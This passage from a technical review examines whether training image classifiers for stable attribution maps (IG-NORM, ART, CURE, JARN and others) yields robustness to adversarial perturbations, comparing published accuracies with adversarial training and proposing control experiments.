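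Poor optimisation may explain part of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues trained both of their methods at a lower learning rate than the baseline on the traffic signs, and report that training became very unstable as networks got deeper. They describe their models' prediction robustness as comparable to that of adversarial training and sometimes better, though it was better only on the flowers.

### ART

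ART's attack tries to lower $c_y$, the cosine between the picture and the true class's gradient, relative to $c_j$, the cosine for the strongest wrong class. It starts from a random point within the budget and takes three steps that raise

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,c_j - c_y}\big).$$

This loss is 0.69 when the two cosines are equal. It falls towards 0.13 as the true class's gradient lines up with the picture and the wrong class's gradient points the opposite way. Training then lowers $L(\tilde{x}) + 0.5\,L_{\text{attr}}(\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed picture.

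Unlike IG-NORM, ART trains the network to classify perturbed pictures. The attack perturbs them to reduce the alignment, without using the classification loss, but training on them may still account for some of the resulting robustness. The perturbations are fairly mild. Each of the attack's three steps changes a pixel by 1.5/255, so the pixel moves at most 4.5/255 from its random starting value, within a budget of 8/255.

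Singh and colleagues trained much larger networks than Chen and colleagues did. They used WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the flowers dataset. They used the narrower WideResNet-40-2 for SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Their baseline was adversarial training with ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and seven on the other datasets, at the same budget of 8/255.

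Under PGD-40, ART's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 37.58%, compared with 44.07% for adversarial training. The figures were 43.56% and 50.12% on SVHN, and 84.66% and 87.49% on GTSRB. ART's gains in adversarial accuracy over the ordinary network were 85%, 87% and 96% as large as those from adversarial training on these datasets. Singh and colleagues call ART's robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, which seems a fair description of these three results. It does not fit the result on the flowers dataset, where ART reached 33.08% and adversarial training 69.85%.

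ART had higher natural accuracy than adversarial training on all four datasets, by about 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and by less than one point on the others. This makes the comparison harder to judge, because a trainer can usually trade some adversarial accuracy for natural accuracy by training against a smaller budget. Singh and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally robust on CIFAR-10 when the attack's budget was below 4/255. Adversarial training at 4/255 or 6/255 might have matched ART on both measures, but their comparison includes only networks trained at 8/255.

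On CIFAR-10, ART had an adversarial accuracy of 37.73% under a 20-step attack and a natural accuracy of 89.84%. Both figures fell between those of two other defences. CURE, which penalises input curvature, had an adversarial accuracy of 41.4% and a natural accuracy of 83.1%. JARN, which regularises the input gradients, had 15.5% and 93.9%.

#### Other kinds of perturbation

ART did better than adversarial training when the attack limited the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation, known as the $\ell_2$ norm, instead of the change to each pixel. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, ART kept 39.65% accuracy and the adversarially trained network 29.68%. An $\ell_2$ attack can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255, and neither network had trained against such changes. The result suggests that ART's robustness carries over better to an unfamiliar attack. It does not show that ART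 beats adversarial training at $\ell_2$ robustness, because Singh and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks.

Against an attack that shifts and rotates the picture, both networks did badly, with 11.13% for ART and 6.76% for adversarial training.

Singh and colleagues also tested 15 common distortions that no attacker chooses, such as noise, blur and fog. ART was more accurate on 14 of them, but its average lead across all 15 was 2.3 points, and it already led by 2.5 points on undistorted pictures. Distortion therefore lowered both networks' accuracy by about the same amount, and ART's better scores reflect the lead it already had.

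#### Adding the adversarial loss to ART

The best result for ART comes from a variant in the paper's appendix. Singh and colleagues added the classification loss to the attack's objective, so the attack searched for images that were both misaligned with their attributions and hard to classify. On CIFAR-10, this variant reached 52.31% accuracy under PGD-40, 8.24 points above adversarial training. With 10,000 test images, that lead is far too large to be explained by the choice of images. The variant's natural accuracy fell to 85.33%, two points below that of the adversarially trained network.

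The variant is not in the count of 12 because it combines the two kinds of training, but it is still the strongest evidence in either paper that an attribution loss can improve on adversarial training. Chen and colleagues tried a similar combination in IG-SUM-NORM and lost accuracy on three of four datasets. ART's alignment loss may work better with the adversarial loss than an IG penalty does, but the two combinations were not tested on the same network.

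### Treating pixels differently

IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM penalise a change in attribution equally at every pixel. Sarkar and colleagues argue that a change at an important pixel damages the attribution map more, and they replace the uniform penalty with two new ones.

The first is the class attribution-based contrastive regularizer (CACR). It computes an IG map for the true class and one for the strongest wrong class, then applies a softmax so that each map's values sum to 1 over the pixels. The penalty falls when the true class's map concentrates on a few pixels and the wrong class's map spreads evenly over the image. Sarkar and colleagues justify this by noting that an object often covers only a small part of an image.

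The second, the weighted attribution change regularizer (WACR), penalizes the change that the perturbation causes in each pixel's attribution. If the change has the opposite sign to the original attribution, the penalty is the size of the change. If it has the same sign, the penalty is the size of the change times the size of the original attribution. For a pixel with an attribution of 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 for a drop of 0.1 and 0.05 for a rise of 0.1. For a pixel with an attribution of 0.1, the penalty for the same rise is 0.01.

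The method uses the IG-SUM-NORM attack with $\beta = 1$, so the attack raises the classification loss together with the summed absolute attributions. Training then lowers the sum of the classification loss on the perturbed image and both penalties. Like IG-SUM-NORM, the method includes a form of adversarial training.

With Chen and colleagues' small networks, Sarkar and colleagues' method had higher adversarial accuracy than IG-SUM-NORM on all four datasets. It trailed adversarial training by 2.94 points on MNIST, 1.40 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.91 on GTSRB, but beat it on the flowers dataset (51.47% against 41.91%). With WideResNet-28-10, it trailed adversarial training on GTSRB (85.17% against 87.49%) and beat it on flowers (74.26% against 69.85%). Sarkar and colleagues write that adversarial training is expected to have the highest adversarial accuracy and that their results confirm this,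 which is true for every dataset they used except flowers.

Sarkar and colleagues report baseline figures that match those of Chen and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues to the last decimal, so their six comparisons reuse the earlier baselines. The training schedules also differ. For the small network on the flower dataset, Sarkar and colleagues trained for 90,000 updates, while Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 70,000 at the same batch size.

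### The lead on the flower photographs

Including these six, attribution-robust training beats adversarial training in 3 of 18 comparisons under attacks with a per-pixel budget, all on the same small flower dataset. The claim that it can beat adversarial training therefore depends heavily on that dataset, unless one also counts the ART variant with the adversarial loss.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, IG-SUM-NORM classified 64 of the 136 attacked photographs correctly, and the adversarially trained network classified 57 correctly. The difference is 5.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points if the two results are treated as independent samples, so chance could easily produce it.

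Both networks classified photographs from the same test set, however, so a more sensitive test can use only the photographs that one network got right and the other got wrong. IG-SUM-NORM must have been right on seven more of these than the other network. For that difference to pass the usual 5% threshold in a sign test, there can be at most nine such photographs, with IG-SUM-NORM right on eight and wrong on one. There were probably many more, since both networks fail on more than half of the test set. If their errors were independent, there would be about 67. Chen and colleagues publish only the totals, but anyone who reruns their code could count these photographs.

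The test also covers only one source of chance. Repeating a method's training with different random starting parameters would give a somewhat different network, but the table has only one figure per method, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

The choice of network matters far more than the choice between these two methods. Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet classified 95 of 136 attacked flower photographs correctly, while Chen and colleagues' small adversarially trained network classified 57. Both groups split the same dataset into 1,224 training and 136 test photographs, though not necessarily with the same photographs in each part. The larger network, which also had a different training schedule, thus classified 38 more attacked photographs correctly, more than five times IG-SUM-NORM's lead over adversarial training. Its natural accuracy was also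 higher, at 92.64% compared with 83.82%.

Singh and colleagues took their figures for IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM from the earlier paper, so their table lists results from the small networks of 2019 alongside results from WideResNets. Adversarial training's lead of 31 photographs over IG-SUM-NORM on the flowers therefore mixes the effect of the training method with that of the network. The table does show that IG-SUM-NORM's 47.06% was a low score for this dataset, but it was still higher than the score of ART, which had the larger network. ART classified 45 attacked photographs correctly, 50 fewer than adversarial training on the same architecture.

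Sarkar and colleagues' results make the earlier result on the flowers dataset less likely to be an accident. Their own lead is 13 photographs with the small network and 6 with WideResNet-28-10, where the baseline is much stronger. The lead of 6 is too small to mean much by itself, and it came with a natural accuracy 2.33 points lower. But the three leads together could reflect a real effect of small datasets. The training set has only 1,224 original photographs, and the rest are altered copies of them. A network can more easily memorise perturbed versions of so few photographs, and almost any extra penalty might reduce this memorisation.

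This explanation can be tested without new data. The full set has 1,360 photographs, so training ten networks per method, each with a different tenth of the photographs held back, would give 1,360 test results instead of 136. Researchers could also add a penalty unrelated to attributions, such as stronger weight decay, to adversarial training. If that helped as much, the flower result would be weak evidence that stabilizing attributions caused the gain.

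The natural accuracies for WideResNet on this dataset also need some caution. ART's 93.21% can't be a share of 136 photographs, because 126 correct answers make 92.65% and 127 make 93.38%. The ordinary network's 93.91% and Sarkar and colleagues' 90.31% don't match a whole number of photographs either. All three figures may be averages over several runs. The adversarial accuracies all match whole numbers of photographs, apart from rounding.

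The results vary more clearly with the training loss than with the dataset. IG-NORM and ART, whose attacks do not directly target the classification loss, lost all eight of their comparisons. IG-SUM-NORM and the method of Sarkar and colleagues, which include the classification loss in the attack, won three out of ten. The ART variant that won on CIFAR-10 also includes it. So in these studies, stable-attribution training beat adversarial training at a per-pixel budget only when it also contained adversarial training.

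### Training without the adversarial loss

Boopathy and colleagues claim a result that would be an exception to this pattern. They train with their two-class penalty and without an adversarial classification loss. They use class activation maps instead of IG because the maps take less computation. They test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

Training with the two-class penalty reportedly outperforms adversarial training, particularly against large perturbations. It is also reportedly more robust than Chen and colleagues' IG-based training and requires less computation. If training on attributions alone can beat adversarial training, robust predictions do not require an adversarial loss. The two-class penalty might succeed where IG-NORM fell short because it also covers the rival class's attribution map.

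How much the claim matters depends on the perturbation budget. The adversarial training objective covers only perturbations within the budget the trainer chose. Outperforming adversarial training on larger perturbations is useful, since real attackers need not stay within that budget. But adversarial training may still be better at the budget it was designed for, which is where it beat IG-NORM and ART.

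*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) generalises the earlier objectives. Its framework minimises the largest dissimilarity between the attribution map of an image and that of any image in its neighbourhood, and the trainer chooses the measure of dissimilarity. The paper derives two methods from this framework, AAT and AdvAAT, both explicitly designed to make predictions robust as well as attributions.

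The paper's abstract claims success on attribution robustness, where its methods do better than earlier ones or about as well. The abstract does not claim that they beat adversarial training on adversarial accuracy. The paper also reports that its methods reduce an unwanted dependence of attribution robustness on some training and estimation parameters, which seemed to affect competing methods critically. This is a reason for caution about the older results, because a method whose scores vary widely with such settings is hard to compare fairly using one configuration.

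### Attributions as a means to robust predictions

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use attributions to make predictions robust, so prediction robustness is the aim rather than a side effect. Stable maps are not an end in themselves in their method, so it is not attribution-robust training in the sense used here, but it relies on the same supposed link between attributions and prediction robustness.

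They compute attributions with LIME, which hides different parts of a picture, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model serve as attributions. The method then flags a feature as spurious if any of three conditions holds:

- Its attribution is high, but a well-trained reference network does not treat it as important.
- The output has a large gradient with respect to it.
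- Its attribution varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

The trainer hides the flagged features in the training pictures and continues training with the loss

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}} .$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises large gradients at the flagged features. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the classification loss on pictures perturbed by a one-step attack. After each round of training, the method recomputes the attributions and flags features again.

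With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this refinement raised accuracy under PGD from 44.06% to 71.41% at a budget of 0.01. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 23.06% to 41.96%. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, less than a third of the 8/255 that Singh and colleagues used, so these percentages aren't comparable with theirs. Under the one-step attack at a budget of 0.03, which is close to 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 21.95% to 50.05%.

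The gains are large, but it is unclear how much the attributions contributed to them. The refined network had adversarial training, and it was compared with the same network before refinement, which had none. Adversarial training with the one-step attack alone would also have raised these figures, possibly by as much. Wang and colleagues report no adversarially trained baseline that would separate the two effects.

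They attacked pictures from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur and other distortions. Averaged over the distortions, the refined network kept 84.81% accuracy under PGD at 0.01, 13 points more than on the undistorted pictures. Under the one-step attack at 0.03, the difference was 32 points. These results are also puzzling, because distorted pictures should be harder to classify under attack. Perhaps the networks in this experiment had trained on distorted pictures, which would make it a different test from the others.

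Wang and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a prediction. They divide the margin between two classes by the size of the gradient, after setting the gradient to zero at the flagged features on the grounds that training has made it small there. But many small gradients can add up, as in the linear classifier with 1,000 weights of size 0.01. If training had flagged every input of that classifier and pushed the weights down to a threshold of 0.01, the bound would treat the gradient as zero and give an infinite safe distance, even though a change of 0.03 per input would flip the prediction. So the 2026 study shows that a training procedure that includes attributions can produce robust predictions, but it adds little evidence that the attributions are responsible.

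### Accuracies beside an adversarially trained baseline

Each cell gives natural accuracy followed by adversarial accuracy, in per cent. The budgets are per pixel except in the row marked $\ell_2$.

| Data, network and budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | ART | CACR + WACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 99.17 / 0.00 | 98.40 / 92.47 | 98.74 / 81.43 | 98.34 / 88.17 | – | 98.41 / 89.53 |
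| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, 0.1 | 90.86 / 0.01 | 85.73 / 73.01 | 85.13 / 65.95 | 85.44 / 70.26 | – | 85.45 / 71.61 |
| GTSRB, small residual, 8/255 | 98.57 / 21.05 | 97.59 / 83.24 | 97.02 / 75.24 | 95.68 / 77.12 | – | 97.57 / 82.33 |
| GTSRB, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 99.43 / 19.9 | 98.36 / 87.49 | – | – | 98.47 / 84.66 | 98.41 / 85.17 |
| Flower, small residual, 8/255 | 86.76 / 0.00 | 83.82 / 41.91 | 85.29 / 24.26 | 82.35 / 47.06 | – | 83.09 / 51.47 |
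| Flower, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 93.91 / 0.00 | 92.64 / 69.85 | – | – | 93.21 / 33.08 | 90.31 / 74.26 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-40-2, 8/255 | 95.66 / 0.00 | 92.84 / 50.12 | – | – | 95.47 / 43.56 | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 95.26 / 0.00 | 87.32 / 44.07 | – | – | 89.84 / 37.58 | – |
| The same, with the adversarial loss added to ART | 95.26 / 0.00 | 87.32 / 44.07 | – | – | 85.33 / 52.31 | – |
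| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, $\ell_2$ attack of size 1.0 | – | 87.32 / 29.68 | – | – | 89.84 / 39.65 | – |

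## Ablations: which part of the training produces the gain

When a network trained for stable attributions resists attack, the cause may be the stability itself, training on perturbed images, smaller gradients, or gradients that resemble the input image. The published comparisons suggest that stability alone adds little prediction robustness. In ART, most of the gain seems to come from aligning the gradient with the image, although training on perturbed images may account for part of it. In IG-NORM, the attribution penalty includes the loss on perturbed images, and that loss alone could explain the gain.

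### The adversarial loss inside IG-NORM

IG-SUM-NORM and ART both train the network to classify perturbed pictures, so neither alone can show that stable attributions protect predictions. IG-NORM has a similar problem, though less obviously, because its penalty also depends on the loss on the perturbed picture.

To see this, take the attributions of the change in loss between a picture $x$ and its perturbed copy $x^*$. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive attributions and $N$ the total size of the negative ones. By completeness, $P - N = L(x^*) - L(x)$. The IG-NORM penalty is $P + N$, which equals $(P - N) + 2N$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the objective is

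$$L(x) + P + N = L(x^*) + 2N .$$

For example, suppose that the loss rises from 0.1 to 2.1, with positive attributions summing to 3 and negative ones to −1. Both sides then equal 4.1. The trainer thus lowers the loss on the perturbed picture after all, together with a second term, $2N$, that measures how much the attributions cancel. (The equality is only approximate in practice, because the trainer replaces the integral with a sum.)

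Without the $2N$ term, the objective is $L(x^*)$, and training against an attack that maximises it is adversarial training. So Chen and colleagues' comparison of IG-NORM with adversarial training is also an ablation of this term. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both methods used the same learning rate, batch size, number of updates and number of attack steps. Including the term raised the top-100 intersection by 8.80 points on MNIST and 13.10 on Fashion-MNIST, but lowered adversarial accuracy by 11.04 and 7.06 points. The pattern was the same on the traffic signs, although IG-NORM also used a lower learning rate there.

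The same algebra turns the IG-SUM-NORM objective into

$$(1+\beta)L(x^*) - \beta L(x) + 2\beta N .$$

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the weight on $N$ is 0 in adversarial training, 0.2 in IG-SUM-NORM (where $\beta = 0.1$) and 2 in IG-NORM. Adversarial accuracy on both datasets falls as this weight rises. The $N$ term might directly harm prediction robustness, or it might just be hard to minimise and interfere with the rest of the training.

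On the flower photographs, where $\lambda$ was 0.1, the IG-NORM objective is $0.9L(x) + 0.1L(x^*) + 0.2N$. The loss on the perturbed picture has only a tenth of the weight it has in adversarial training, which may explain IG-NORM's poor result there. Its good results on the other datasets are weaker evidence for a side effect than they first appear.

### Replacing ART's attribution loss

Singh and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with five attribution losses. The table also includes their ordinary and adversarially trained networks and the ART variant with the classification loss in its attack.

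| Training | Top-100 intersection | Kendall's correlation | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.25% | 0.49 | 95.26% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 69.00% | 0.72 | 87.32% | 44.07% |
| Penalty on the change in the gradient | 74.78% | 0.71 | 91.34% | 15.15% |
| Euclidean distance between gradient and picture | 68.41% | 0.70 | 91.66% | 16.64% |
| Cosine between gradient and picture | 91.25% | 0.89 | 89.21% | 35.95% |
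| ART, using the least likely class as the wrong class | 90.75% | 0.83 | 89.94% | 37.93% |
| ART, using the strongest wrong class | 92.90% | 0.92 | 89.84% | 37.50% |
| ART, with the classification loss in the attack | 74.24% | 0.78 | 85.33% | 52.31% |

Penalizing the change in the gradient is the most direct form of attribution-robust training in the table. It gave a higher top-100 intersection than adversarial training and nearly the same Kendall's correlation, but about a third of the adversarial accuracy. If stable attributions were what protected predictions, this network's adversarial accuracy should have been much higher.

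Replacing the Euclidean distance with the cosine in the loss raised adversarial accuracy by 19 points. Both losses fall as the gradient comes to resemble the picture, but the Euclidean distance also depends on the gradient's length. Singh and colleagues suggest that the cosine works better because it avoids the mismatch in scale between the gradient and the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so after normalisation to unit variance its typical length is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. The Euclidean distance reaches zero only if the gradient is equally long, and a long gradient means that small changes to the picture can move the logit a lot. The Euclidean loss may therefore have made the network more fragile while aligning its gradient with the picture.

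The rest of ART's loss matters much less for predictions. Comparing the true class's gradient with that of the strongest wrong class gained only 1.55 points over the plain cosine loss, and using the least likely class instead worked about as well. With one training run per loss, such small differences could be due to chance. They give little support to the theoretical argument that ART makes predictions robust by separating the cosines of the true class and the strongest wrong class.

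It is less clear how much of the 19-point jump comes from alignment itself. ART's attack searches for pictures with a high attribution loss, so changing that loss can also change the pictures the network trains on. Singh and colleagues do not say whether every variant computed its classification loss on perturbed pictures.

Increasing the weight $\lambda$ of the attribution loss improved both attribution robustness and prediction robustness until about 0.75, after which they levelled off and natural accuracy began to fall. The form of the attack stays the same as $\lambda$ changes, so this is further evidence that the attribution loss contributes to the gain.

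#### Adding the classification loss to the attack

In the last row of the table, the two kinds of robustness move in opposite directions. When the attack also raised the classification loss, adversarial accuracy increased from 37.50% to 52.31%, but the top-100 intersection dropped from 92.90% to 74.24%. The network trained directly on gradient change had almost the same intersection, but its adversarial accuracy was only 15.15%.

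Across the seven networks other than the ordinary one, the rank correlation between top-100 intersection and adversarial accuracy is −0.07. With Kendall's correlation as the attribution score, it is 0.32. Seven networks are too few to distinguish either number from zero, but a strong link between stable attribution maps and stable predictions should still have shown up.

### Smaller gradients and lower curvature

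Training methods that regularise gradients without trying to stabilise an attribution map can also help separate the explanations. In 2018, Ross and Doshi-Velez used input-gradient regularisation, the penalty on large gradients in Proposition 2, to make networks more robust and easier to interpret.

The penalty seems to add very little robustness on CIFAR-10. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained a network with it and measured an adversarial accuracy of 0.05% under five steps of PGD and 0% under ten. The network's natural accuracy was 95.7%, slightly above the ordinary network's 95.0%. Robust CIFAR-10 networks usually lose natural accuracy, so the penalty may have been too weak.

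Gradient penalties did better in other experiments. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) penalises the gradients of all the outputs together and reports a significant gain in robustness to random and adversarial perturbations, mainly on MNIST. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applies such a penalty in a second phase after ordinary training, and finds that combining it with adversarial training improves robustness further. Smaller gradients can therefore help, but the CIFAR-10 result makes them an unlikely explanation for ART's 37.58%.

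#### CURE

The gradient of the loss can be small at a picture but grow quickly nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces this growth, which they call the curvature of the loss. To test whether lower curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, they trained networks to have low curvature without training them to classify adversarial pictures.

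Their theory approximates the loss around a picture by a quadratic function in a two-class problem. If the loss can rise by $c$ before the prediction changes, the gradient has length $\|g\|$ and the largest curvature is $\nu$, then the smallest successful perturbation $r^*$ satisfies

$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 1$, this guaranteed distance is 1 when the curvature approaches zero and 0.5 when the curvature is 4. Doubling the gradient norm at zero curvature also halves the distance. A robust network thus needs both a small gradient and low curvature, which keeps the gradient small as the input changes.

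Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

$$\|\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)\|^2$$

to the classification loss on the unperturbed picture. The vector $z$ has length 1 and points in the direction of the gradient's signs. On CIFAR-10, $h$ was 1.5 on the 0–255 brightness scale. Spread over 3,072 colour values, this moves each value by only about 0.03 brightness steps, far less than the 8 steps allowed to an attacker.

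With a WideResNet-28-10, 20 epochs of this training raised adversarial accuracy under PGD-20 from 0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Accuracy was 41.1% with 40 or 100 PGD steps and 44.5% under a gradient-free attack. So a network can gain most of the robustness of adversarial training without being trained to classify perturbed images.

At first sight this is also a strong result for attribution stability, because CURE's penalty is exactly the change in the gradient map of the loss. But Singh and colleagues' penalty on gradient change produced only 15.15%. One difference is that they stabilised the gradient of the true class's logit. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

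$$\nabla L = \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j - \nabla f_y ,$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. It depends on every class, including the one an attacker might choose. When the network is confident and correct, it is also close to zero, so keeping it stable means keeping it small. A stable logit gradient can still be large, as it is in a fragile linear classifier. The two experiments also differ in their training schedules and in the size of the perturbation, so this explanation needs a test in which only the output being differentiated changes.

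Later work has used the curvature argument to derive robustness guarantees. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses an upper bound on a network's curvature to calculate a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. Training can then aim to increase this distance for correctly classified pictures or to lower the curvature bound. This supports the view that low curvature is a cause of robustness, without relying on the strength of any particular attack, but the method does not use attribution maps.

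### Alignment without adversarial pictures

Chan and colleagues tested alignment more directly with their method, JARN. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real pictures from gradients of the classifier's loss that have passed through a small adaptor layer. They train the classifier to produce gradients that look enough like pictures to fool the discriminator. JARN uses no adversarial pictures, but it adds uniform random noise within the perturbation budget to the training pictures.

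The experiments control for this noise by training a model on noisy pictures alone. On CIFAR-10, this model had 7.48% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 15.5% for JARN. On SVHN, the figures were 9.21% and 26.79%. On MNIST, under PGD-40, they were 0.02% and 98.1%. So noise could account for about half of JARN's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a third on SVHN and almost none on MNIST. JARN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% after 5 attack steps to 27.6% after 10 and 15.5% after 20, so it was still falling quickly and might drop further with more steps.

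ART's attack also starts by adding uniform noise. The 7.48% therefore gives a rough idea of what ART might gain from noise alone, though the networks and attacks were not identical.

Chan and colleagues also combined JARN with adversarial training that uses a one-step attack. One-step training alone reached only 0.01% accuracy under PGD-20, and adding JARN raised this to 46.7%. The network trained without JARN had failed in a well-known way, classifying 94.5% of pictures correctly under the one-step attack, more than its 91.7% on clean pictures, but almost none under PGD. The alignment term prevented this failure, but another regulariser, such as a curvature penalty, might have done so too.

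#### Aligned gradients from class averages and diffusion models

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained a classifier without any perturbed pictures. Adversarially trained networks have gradients that make sense to people. Changing a picture of a cat along the gradient for "dog" makes it begin to look like a dog. Ganz and colleagues asked whether training a network to have such gradients would make it robust.

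Their loss adds a cosine term for every class $c$ to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L(x) + \lambda \sum_{c} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla f(x)_c,\ t_c(x)\big)\Big).$$

The target $t_c(x)$ is a direction that should make the picture look more like class $c$. Three of the four kinds of target point from the picture towards an example of the class, which can be an arbitrary training picture, the average of all the class's pictures, or the nearest picture in the class.

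The fourth kind comes from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The model can estimate the direction that makes a noisy picture more probable, either in general or as a member of class $c$. Subtracting the general direction from the class-specific one gives the direction that makes the class label more probable.

They tested the networks with AutoAttack instead of PGD. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

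| Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | AutoAttack, 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Target: one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: nearest picture in the class | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, per-pixel budget | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
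| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ budget | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

Alignment alone therefore produces substantial robustness, even with a target as crude as a class average. This robustness is much closer to that from adversarial training under the $\ell_2$ attack than under the per-pixel attack. Ganz and colleagues suspect this is because the cosine is itself a Euclidean measure. Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients more aligned and the networks more robust.

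The results varied a lot with the network and the dataset. On STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures, alignment with the diffusion targets reached 43.53% at a per-pixel budget of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of target reached 22.1% at 8/255, but at most 0.21% with the three simpler targets, so alignment with a plausible direction is evidently not always enough.

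Noise may also explain part of the diffusion result. The classifier never trains on noisy pictures, but the diffusion model does, and the targets it supplies describe how the class probability changes around a noisy version of the picture. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found aligned gradients in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Matching a diffusion model's gradients could give the classifier some of the same smoothing. The simpler targets don't have this problem and still gave between 7.51% and 13.50% at 8/255.

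#### Why alignment might work

A two-dimensional experiment by Ganz and colleagues suggests a mechanism. The data points lie on the line $x_2 = 2x_1$, in clusters that alternate between two classes. The centres of neighbouring clusters are about 45 units apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be about 22 units from each. An attacker who can move a point by at most 15 units should therefore almost always fail.

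With ordinary training, the network classified every test point correctly, but the attack changed its prediction on all of them. Because all the data lie on the line, ordinary training does not discourage the network from placing its decision boundary just beside the line, where a small step off it changes the prediction. The alignment targets in this experiment point from one data point to another, so they lie along the line, and the loss penalises any part of the gradient that points off it. With this loss, accuracy under attack was 75.5%.

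Real pictures may behave similarly, since most changes to individual pixels don't produce another natural picture. The example also shows why alignment is hard to separate from gradient size, since removing the part of the gradient that points off the line changes both the gradient's direction and its length. Ganz and colleagues stress that their loss penalises only direction, but training with it can still change the gradient's length. Reporting that length relative to the margin for each network would show how much of the gain comes from smaller gradients.

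They also added the alignment loss to adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, the loss added 0.91 points under the $\ell_2$ attack and 3.89 under the per-pixel attack. For a larger network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it added 5.25 and 2.24 points. These gains are much smaller than those over ordinary training, so alignment and adversarial pictures seem to provide much of the same robustness.

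### The missing control

The remaining question about ART is how much of its robustness comes from its perturbed training pictures. Two choices are involved, whether the classification loss uses clean or perturbed pictures and whether the training includes the attribution loss. The published CIFAR-10 results for WideResNet-28-10 cover only two of the four combinations:

| Pictures in the classification loss | Without the attribution loss | With the attribution loss |
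|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | – |
| Perturbed by ART's attack | – | 37.58% |

The most useful missing experiment is the lower left one. It would run ART's attack as usual and train the network to classify the perturbed pictures, but set $\lambda$ to zero when updating the parameters. An adversarial accuracy near the 7.48% that Chan and colleagues got from noise would mean that most of ART's robustness comes from the attribution loss, while an accuracy above 30% would mean that most of it comes from training on the perturbed pictures.

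The attack depends on the network, so removing the attribution loss would change the network's gradients and the pictures the attack finds. Researchers could therefore run a second version that saves the perturbed pictures from a normal ART run and trains a new network on them. Any difference between the two versions' results would show how much it matters that the attack keeps adapting to the network.

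IG-NORM needs a different control because its penalty already contains the loss on the perturbed picture $x^*$. One could train on $L(x) + 2\min(P, N)$, which penalises attributions only to the extent that they cancel each other out. Any resulting prediction robustness would have to come from the attributions, since the objective no longer rewards a low loss on $x^*$.

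## Attack tests: how hard the robustness claims were tried

Most of the adversarial accuracies in the training studies come from one attack, PGD on the cross-entropy loss. A network on which PGD works poorly will look more robust than it is. Singh et al. ran enough further tests on CIFAR-10 to make ART's robustness there credible. The comparisons with adversarial training are much less reliable, because none of Singh et al., Chen et al. and Sarkar et al. reports a gradient-free attack on both networks being compared.

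### Why the measured figure can only be too high

Adversarial accuracy is an upper estimate of robustness because an attack tests very few of the permitted perturbations. At 8/255, each colour value can be changed to any of up to 17 whole numbers, including its original value, so a CIFAR-10 picture has up to $17^{3072}$ perturbed copies, of which PGD-40 tests 40.

Adding a second attack, and counting only the pictures that survive both, can lower adversarial accuracy but never raise it.

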